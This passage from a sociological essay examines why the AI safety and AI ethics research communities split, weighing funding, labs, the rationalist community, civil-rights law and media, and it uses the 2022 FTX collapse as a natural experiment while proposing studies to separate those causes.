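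METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from lab employees when the publication Transformer checked. A critic of effective altruism could reasonably say that a field that depends on such gifts will hesitate to oppose the labs. The gifts also make it hard to separate the explanations for the split, because a gift from an Anthropic employee who reads LessWrong is evidence for three of them at once: philanthropy, labs and the rationalist community.

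### Why controlling for money can mislead

Researchers often try to separate related causes by controlling for some of them, which means comparing only cases where those causes are equal. This works for a confounder, but controlling for a mediator can hide the effect of any cause that operates through it.

Two hypothetical cities are alike except that one has an active rationalist group. The group attracts $10 million a year in grants, which supports ten AI safety organisations at $1 million each, and its members start two more as volunteers. The group has therefore added 12 organisations to its city.

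In this example the rationalist community brought in all the money, so comparing only cities with equal funding hides most of the community's effect. A researcher who made that comparison would find that cities with a rationalist group have only two more organisations than cities without one, instead of 12 more. She might then wrongly conclude that the community hardly matters and that money explains nearly all of the difference.

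Ignoring the community would distort the estimate for money instead. The city with $10 million has 12 more organisations than the other, so each $1 million would seem to produce 1.2 organisations, although it really produces one. A researcher should therefore control for the community when measuring the effect of money, but should not control for money when measuring the full effect of the community. A single calculation that includes both can't measure both of these effects, so its results would not give a fair comparison of the two explanations.

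In practice, a city that attracts $10 million without a rationalist group probably has some other advantage, such as a rich technology industry or a famous university, and that advantage may also produce organisations. Cities with equal funding would then differ in more than whether they have a rationalist group, so even the figure of two could be wrong.

Dates help separate the explanations to some extent. Money that Anthropic's staff give in 2027 can't have caused anything in 2015, so a careful study would treat early and late donations as separate causes. But the forums, the first donors and the first institutes developed together over about fifteen years, and few records from that period show who persuaded whom.

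### When causes work together

The five explanations are compatible, because the causes may have had different effects. The forums could have produced the safety camp, and American civil-rights law could have shaped the ethics camp. Donors and labs could then have multiplied the number of people employed in each field, and newspapers and social networks could have turned the camps' differences into hostility by giving them a place to argue publicly.

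If that is what happened, nobody can divide the blame for the split into percentages. Suppose a public fight needs two well-staffed camps, which money pays for, and an audience, which the media provide. There would be no fight without the staff or without the audience, so money and the media each seem responsible for 100% of it, and the shares add up to 200%. One can still ask what would have happened without the money.

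Causes can also replace each other. A safety researcher who loses a grant or leaves a lab job may find the other. In that case, removing the donors today would change little, even if their money originally built the safety camp.

An account with several stages is easy to fit to nine countries after the fact, so it has to rule out some outcomes. The evidence would count against it if a country had two large, well-funded camps making their cases in the same newspapers and no quarrel after several years, or if two small, poor camps had a bitter local quarrel. None of the nine countries clearly fits either description. Sweden comes closest to the first, with rich donors on both sides, but its camps are small by American standards.

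### The collapse of FTX

The bankruptcy of FTX on 11 November 2022 looks like a natural experiment, in which one possible cause changes suddenly and the others do not. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to AI safety, while the foundations that funded AI ethics drew on older fortunes unconnected to FTX.

His Future Fund had opened only that February. It planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and by September it had awarded $160 million, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022). That total covered all its causes, including vaccines. AI safety received about $32 million between February and August, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. The 2026 genealogy of AI safety traces only $18.7 million of this to named recipients.

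The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on the day of the bankruptcy. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised. According to ABI, an American association of bankruptcy specialists, some university researchers never got their money, and others tried to repay grants before a court could order them to.

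This was a serious loss for a small field. At the pace of its first six months, the fund would have given AI safety about $64 million a year. Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller fund for effective altruist donors, gave the field roughly $80 million between them in 2023. The explanations predict different results:

- **Philanthropy:** the safety camp should shrink or grow more slowly, and ethics researchers should have less reason to resent it.
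- **Lab location:** little should change. Anthropic had already received Bankman-Fried's investment, and FTX's creditors could sell the shares without taking money out of the company.
- **Rationalist community:** the forums should carry on, but the scandal might put off recruits.
- **Civil-rights tradition:** nothing should change in the ethics camp.
- **English-language media:** hostility should increase, because reporters now had a scandal about effective altruism to write about.

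The number of safety papers didn't fall after the collapse. The genealogy's count rose 22% in the year of the collapse, from 351 in 2021 to 427 in 2022, and 108% the next year, to 890. It reached 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025. Hostility didn't fall either, as the row over the open letter showed within five months of the collapse.

That seems to count against the philanthropy explanation, but OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX's bankruptcy. Interest in AI then grew so fast that it could have hidden the effect of even a large loss of funding. There might have been 1,000 safety papers in 2023 if FTX had survived, but nobody can tell from the yearly totals.

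Other donors also replaced part of the money. Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees with their career plans, and it supported some of the affected organisations separately. Money and output can also be only loosely connected. Redwood Research's recorded grants from Open Philanthropy and FTX fell from $17.3 million in 2022 to $5.3 million in 2023, yet it set out its research agenda on AI control that year. However, it may still have been spending the earlier grants, since nonprofits often spread a large grant over several years.

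Papers are a poor measure of donors' influence, because universities and companies pay many of the authors. The most important question about the split is whether people in the two camps worked together more or less after the collapse. Roytburg and Miller could not answer it, because they calculated homophily for 2020 to 2025 as a whole. They plotted papers by year, but not collaborations between camps.

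The collapse affected funding and also badly damaged effective altruism's reputation. Kahn warned that disillusioned students might stay away from AI safety. If they had, it would have been hard to tell whether the reason was the lost funding or their dislike of the movement. The collapse also affected ProPublica, which published "Machine Bias" and matters to the ethics camp. Bankman-Fried's family foundation had promised it $5 million to report on pandemics, but put the remaining payments on hold.

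In an article published on 15 November 2022, before ChatGPT and the open letters, Kahn called the division between safety and ethics "increasingly entrenched and bitter". He was one journalist, but he covered AI full time and had no need to exaggerate. His description suggests that the hostility was well advanced before the front-page stories of 2023, at a time when the safety camp had just become richer than ever. That timing fits the idea that money caused resentment, though the resentment continued after Bankman-Fried lost his fortune.

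A researcher could match people who lost their Future Fund grants with similar people funded by Open Philanthropy, and follow both groups' jobs and co-authors for three years. The Future Fund's list of grants is no longer on its website, but an archived copy survives. Both groups lived through the release of ChatGPT, so it couldn't explain a difference between them. If donors keep the camps apart, the people who lost their grants should have moved towards universities and ethics researchers more often than the other group. If they mostly went to labs, that would suggest labs and donors can replace each other.

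### Studies that could separate the causes

The most valuable study would measure co-authorship by country and record who paid. Roytburg and Miller have done some of the preparation: they took part of their data from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research that also lists authors' institutions and countries, and promised to release their code and filtered papers. Someone could add the funders and employers named in each paper, then compare people within the same country. If donors matter most, safety researchers with grants from effective altruists should work with ethics researchers less often than safety researchers on public salaries do. If labs matter most, lab employees should work with outsiders less often than either group does.

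Such a study should label each author by earlier papers and then look at later collaborations, so that the same papers don't determine both. It would also have to account for small numbers, because in a country with only 100 authors the result could depend on a few people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, overall homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7%.

Researchers who move abroad offer one way to separate the explanations. Someone who leaves Paris for San Francisco keeps her training and most of her opinions but gets new neighbours, employers and funders. If such researchers stop working with people from the other camp after they move, something about the new place is probably responsible. The main weakness is that people choose to move, and some go to San Francisco because they have already picked a side.

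A test of the media explanation should count news stories in several languages that present the two camps as rivals, starting around 2018. Readers fluent in each language would identify these stories without knowing what result the study expected.

Montreal would be a good place to test the media explanation, because it has a large AI research community and daily newspapers in both English and French. Researchers there share a city, laws and employers whichever newspaper they read. If English-language coverage creates hostility, those who mainly follow the French-language press should be less hostile. Many read both languages, though, so the difference might be small.

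Grants to new countries could provide the best test of whether philanthropy explains the split. When a donor starts funding AI safety in a country, researchers can compare the ethics and safety camps there with those in similar countries that don't yet have grants. But donors tend to choose places where people are already active, so growth after a grant may only continue an earlier trend. Comparing applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly missed would reduce this problem. A funder could go further and draw lots among applicants it rates equally, as the British Academy does for its small research grants.

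Any method requires a record of who works with whom in the ethics and safety camps before the grants begin. Most of the Anthropic shares that employees might donate will stay locked until spring 2027, which leaves a few months to make that record.
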